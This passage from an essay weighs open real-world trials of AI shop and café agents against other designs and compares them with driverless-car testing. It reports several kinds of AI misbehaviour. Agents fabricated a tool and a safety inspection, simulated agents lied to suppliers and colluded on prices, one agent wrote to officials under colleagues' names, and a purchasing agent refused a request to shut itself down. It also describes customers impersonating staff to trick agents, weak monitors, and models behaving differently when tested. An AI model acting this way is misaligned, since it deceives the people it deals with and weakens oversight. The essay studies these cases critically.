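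Petersson made such a forecast in his June talk to chief operating officers. He told them that the danger to established companies would come from rivals with "basically" no humans in them, and Lichtenberg reports that Petersson didn't expect the chief operating officer of the future to have many colleagues. An executive who finds that dystopian still has a reason to buy agents before competitors do. One talk won't change an industry, and a frightening forecast can also have the opposite effect by giving unions and lawmakers a reason to act. Either way, making the forecast to the people who will decide the outcome can influence what they do.

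The reply requires only that some companies are likely to deploy agents badly, which few people would dispute. It doesn't have to assume that deployment is inevitable. But without that assumption, Andon Labs can't argue that its only choice is between going first and letting someone worse go first. It has to show that the benefits of open trials outweigh their drawbacks.

### What the trials revealed

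Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) is the strongest evidence for the reply. By then the company had put seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. The machines ran on six models, served more than 500 people and took over $14,000 in sales. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in.

The report describes faults that few businesses would willingly disclose. During a "Happy Hour" promotion, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 priced everything at $1 and agreed to sell a customer a Tesla Cybertruck. It later estimated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,345, against $40 in revenue, and cancelled orders after asking Andon Labs for guidance. It also sold one customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit.

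An agent running on GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that filled Amazon shopping carts, but the tool did not exist. When an Andon Labs employee doubted the claim, the agent gave him the tool's name and a list of its inputs. Another agent, running on an openly available OpenAI model, made up a safety inspection with a date, findings and a link to the document.

A company that deployed such agents quietly would probably have corrected the prices and kept the rest to itself. Its customers would have known about their own bargains but not about the pattern. The operators are right on this point. Managers who privately ask chatbots whom to dismiss are a good example of what the public doesn't see.

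But the machines in the report were in private offices. The public learned about the faults because Andon Labs wrote about them, which it could have done without opening a shop on Union Street. A company can also run a shop that anyone can visit and publish very little. When someone online asked for logs that separated human decisions from Luna's, Andon Market replied in Luna's voice with examples, such as orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards that nobody had approved in advance, but no logs.

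Watching an agent is also harder than the launch post implies. In 2025 Andon Labs could read nearly every conversation with customers, but not everything else its agents wrote and did. Other AI models therefore checked short stretches of each agent's activity as it happened, and a more capable model periodically reviewed longer ones. The company admitted that the short checks often couldn't establish whether an agent was telling the truth, because they included too little of what had come before.

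The people who used the machines were also unusual, since staff at the AI companies tried to trick each agent several times on most days. Andon Labs valued this as free testing and accepted that it made the trials less realistic. The faults it exposed may differ from those that appear when a tired supplier accepts an agent's order without question.

### Who carries the stakes

The sums are modest for the operators, but the shop and the café also affect employees' jobs and take up suppliers' and officials' time. Andon Labs' guarantee of pay protects the staff at Andon Market, but it also means the trial can't show what would happen to workers whose employer made no such guarantee.

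The stakes also depend on what an agent can do without asking. In 2025 a customer who pretended to have $1 million asked one of the vending agents to find him new language algorithms, and it drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing some. A person at Andon Labs reviewed the draft and blocked it. Someone else copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but a person had to place the order, and nobody did. Andon Labs promised to keep people in charge of high-stakes actions until it was certain that the models and its controls could withstand such tricks.

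Eight months later, the café's agent was writing to the police and suppliers without such a check. According to Moneywise, the company still reviews large purchases at the San Francisco shop, so it may consider only spending high-stakes, which would mean it protects its own money more carefully than other people's time.

The company says on its Y Combinator profile that "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage". It may mean that people can't check the work of thousands of agents. That is plausible, since the company struggled to read the output of seven machines. But a human in the loop stopped both the MIT email and the cheap laptops.

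### Whether the findings changed anything

The founders told reporters that they run the shop to learn how to build more ethical systems. If so, what they learn should change later systems.

One traceable example comes from Andon Labs itself. Before Luna, the company had an office agent called Bengt, which hired a man named Vadim to assemble a gym. Bengt gave him instructions by phone, watched him through a camera, and paid him ten times the minimum wage. It didn't tell him it was an AI or that it was watching. Vadim told the company afterwards that he had guessed it was an AI from the voice and found it funny. In *Towards a happy future with AI employers*, Andon Labs promised to make sure Bengt disclosed both next time.

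The post describes the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 as recent, so the post probably appeared before Luna started interviewing. Yet an employee told Sources that Luna revealed it was an AI only toward the end of her interview, which she found jarring. Mona's job advert in April disclosed in its first line that Mona was an AI. The company may have learned from its first attempt, but Mona then wrote to the alcohol licensing office under its colleagues' names.

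Andon Labs has more influence on AI companies through its main business, testing their models before release. Sources describes a simulated vending trade in which Claude models lied to suppliers, invented rivals' prices and fixed prices with competing agents far more often than other leading models. Anthropic's Mythos model made a competitor depend on it for supplies and then dictated the competitor's prices. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 won a round simply by charging less. Petersson said Anthropic took the results very seriously and wanted to fix them.

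This is the best evidence that Andon Labs' findings reach the people who build the models. But it comes from a simulation that Andon Labs ran hundreds of times, with no real shop, staff or customers. Petersson has also asked for Anthropic's constitution to address how an AI should treat people it employs, a subject that grew out of the real trials. If Anthropic adds such a passage and credits Bengt or Luna, the defenders will have a much better example.

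### Other ways to find out

The operators usually compare their trials with deployment that nobody sees, which makes the trials look good. There are several options in between.

Simulation is the cheapest option. Researchers can run the same month hundreds of times and change one thing at a time, which Anthropic did not do in its office shop. But a simulation has no real people to annoy, and it includes only the obstacles its designers have thought of. Few would have guessed that a digital identity system would determine which suppliers a café's agent chose. Models may also detect that the situation isn't real. Petersson complained on LessWrong that OpenAI gives GPT-5 the current date, so a model running a simulated shop in a made-up year can detect the mismatch. If a model behaves better when there are signs of a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves in real use.

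A trial with volunteers, like the first phase of Project Vend, includes real people. But it misses the reactions of people who don't know or don't care that they are dealing with an agent, who make up most of the economy.

Keeping a trial out of public view does not by itself make it safe. In 2026 some agents under test got into outside organisations' computer systems without permission, and the companies involved disclosed it only later.

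Almost any of these designs could require a person to approve the agent's decisions, though that would hide the consequences of bad ones. The "shadow copy" that Petersson recommended to executives restricts the agent further if none of its decisions take effect. Andon Labs could have run one with a willing café owner and compared the agent's orders with the owner's. But an agent that only gives advice doesn't anger a barista at midnight, so the trial would have revealed little about working for an AI.

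A regulator could also supervise the trials. Since 2016 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority has let firms test new financial products on a limited number of real customers under its oversight, and the EU's AI Act provides for similar "regulatory sandboxes". A labour inspectorate could let an agent manage ten volunteers for three months and keep the power to end the trial. But the inspectorate would see companies on their best behaviour, and companies with something to hide would not apply. Supervised trials could also contribute to normalization, since inspectors who watch a well-run trial every week may grow used to agents sooner than people who read about a vending machine.

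Without trials, customers and employees would be the first to find out how agents fail. Whether that is worse than an open trial depends on the law. If firms may deploy agents anyway, a ban on experiments would stop only the people who publish their results. But if firms must first show that an agent is safe, forgoing trials would at most delay deployment.

Office trials with willing customers had already revealed much of what has been learned from the shops so far, including the agents' overgenerous discounts, invented facts and forgotten rules. The open trials added evidence about officials, suppliers and paid employees. An operator can justify an open trial if it has questions about those people, but it then owes them more than it owes visitors who come for the novelty.

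### What happened with driverless cars

The same argument arose earlier over testing driverless cars on public roads. Since 2014, California has required companies to get a testing permit, report collisions within ten days, and publish each year how often a human had to take over. Arizona required much less. In December 2016 Uber refused to apply for a California permit, lost the registrations of its test cars there, and moved them to Arizona, whose governor publicly welcomed them.

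On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, found that the sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside marked crossings. Uber had switched off the car's factory emergency braking while its own system was driving. The woman hired to take over in an emergency was watching a television programme on her phone, and some months earlier Uber had stopped putting a second employee in the car.

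The board mainly blamed the driver's inattention, but also Uber's weak supervision and Arizona's weak oversight. The driver was there to supervise the car, but failed because long stretches without incident had made the task dull. A person who approves an agent's orders all day has a similar job. Arizona suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash.

The second case is Cruise, a General Motors company that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise taxi, which hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to the department, Cruise had not shown it the part of the video where the taxi dragged her, and officials learned of the dragging from another agency.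 Cruise disputed this, but in 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators a false report and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxis that December.

The many witnesses on the street brought the collision to light but not the dragging, which was in Cruise's own recordings. The important safeguards were the company's duty to report and the state's power to withdraw its permits, and Cruise lost the business because it hid the evidence.

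By 2026 Waymo's driverless cars carried paying passengers in several American cities. The trials and services had got people used to the cars, as the critics of agents would predict. In San Francisco, support for them was much higher in 2025 than just before the Cruise crash. The trials and services had also kept exposing faults. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded its cars illegally passing the buses while they were stopped. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Regulation grew along with familiarity, which gives some support to the defenders of open trials.

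The comparison with driverless cars is less reassuring in other ways. A driverless car needs a permit, but an AI shop manager needs none beyond those any shop needs. A crash brings police and an ambulance, whereas a false endorsement or a badly reasoned dismissal leaves little trace outside the operator's files. Outside scrutiny of agent trials therefore depends more on what operators choose to publish than scrutiny of car trials did.

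### When the reply holds

The reply's premises suggest what an operator would have to do. Trials reveal faults only if outsiders can see what happened, including what people told the agent, since a leading question from staff turned Luna's proposed warning into a dismissal. An independent party must also be able to check the operator's account, as Cruise's case shows. The stakes stay small only if the people affected have agreed to take part and the operator has decided in advance what would end the trial. The operator also has to use the findings to change a product.

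A stopping rule should bind the operator and not depend on the agent. Lichtenberg reports that Andon Labs' purchasing agent refused when a Fortune employee asked it to shut itself down and return control to a human. An agent shouldn't let just any customer switch it off, and in 2025 Andon Labs had seen no agent resist a shutdown. Still, Petersson's joke about a self-preservation instinct doesn't replace a stopping rule.

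The table applies these conditions to the six experiments. It is based on what operators and reporters have published, so it may leave out rules that operators haven't made public.

| Experiment | Record of human intervention | Stopping rule | Consent | Independent review | Results that changed a product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | Excerpts, and a description of the staff's role | None announced; lasted about a month | Yes, from employees | None | Better tools for the same shop |
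| *Wall Street Journal* machine | Reporters' account | None announced; ended after three weeks | Yes, from newsroom staff | Reporters wrote their own account | None documented |
| AI Village | Public transcripts | None announced | No, for people who got emails | None, but anyone can read the transcripts | New instructions for the agents, after complaints |
| Alpha Arena, first season | Nof1 claims there was none | A 17-day season | Hardly needed in an open market | None, but the trades are public | Nof1's plans for its own models |
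| Andon Market | Extracts, mainly on the dismissal | None announced | Staff, though some applicants learned late | *TIME* read logs of the dismissal | None documented outside Andon Labs |
| Andon Café | Selected episodes | None announced | Staff, but not suppliers or officials | A labour inspection, according to Petersson | None documented outside Andon Labs |

None of the experiments meets all the conditions. The reply works best for the first phase of Project Vend, where the customers were employees and the wholesaler was in on the plan. It works worst for the café, which reached the most people who had no say. AI Village has the fullest records but is one of the worst on consent. Even these records take some skill to use. Willison couldn't easily find the email to Rob Pike on the project's replay page, so he downloaded the underlying data and had an AI search it.

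Most of the conditions are practical. At least one operator has already met each of them except independent review, which nobody has met in full. A stopping rule would take very little to adopt. At the rate of its first five months, Andon Market will use up the rest of its $100,000 in about eight more months, in the spring of 2027, when its lease will have roughly two years left. Andon Labs could announce now whether it will close the shop, give Luna more money or put a person in charge when the money runs out.
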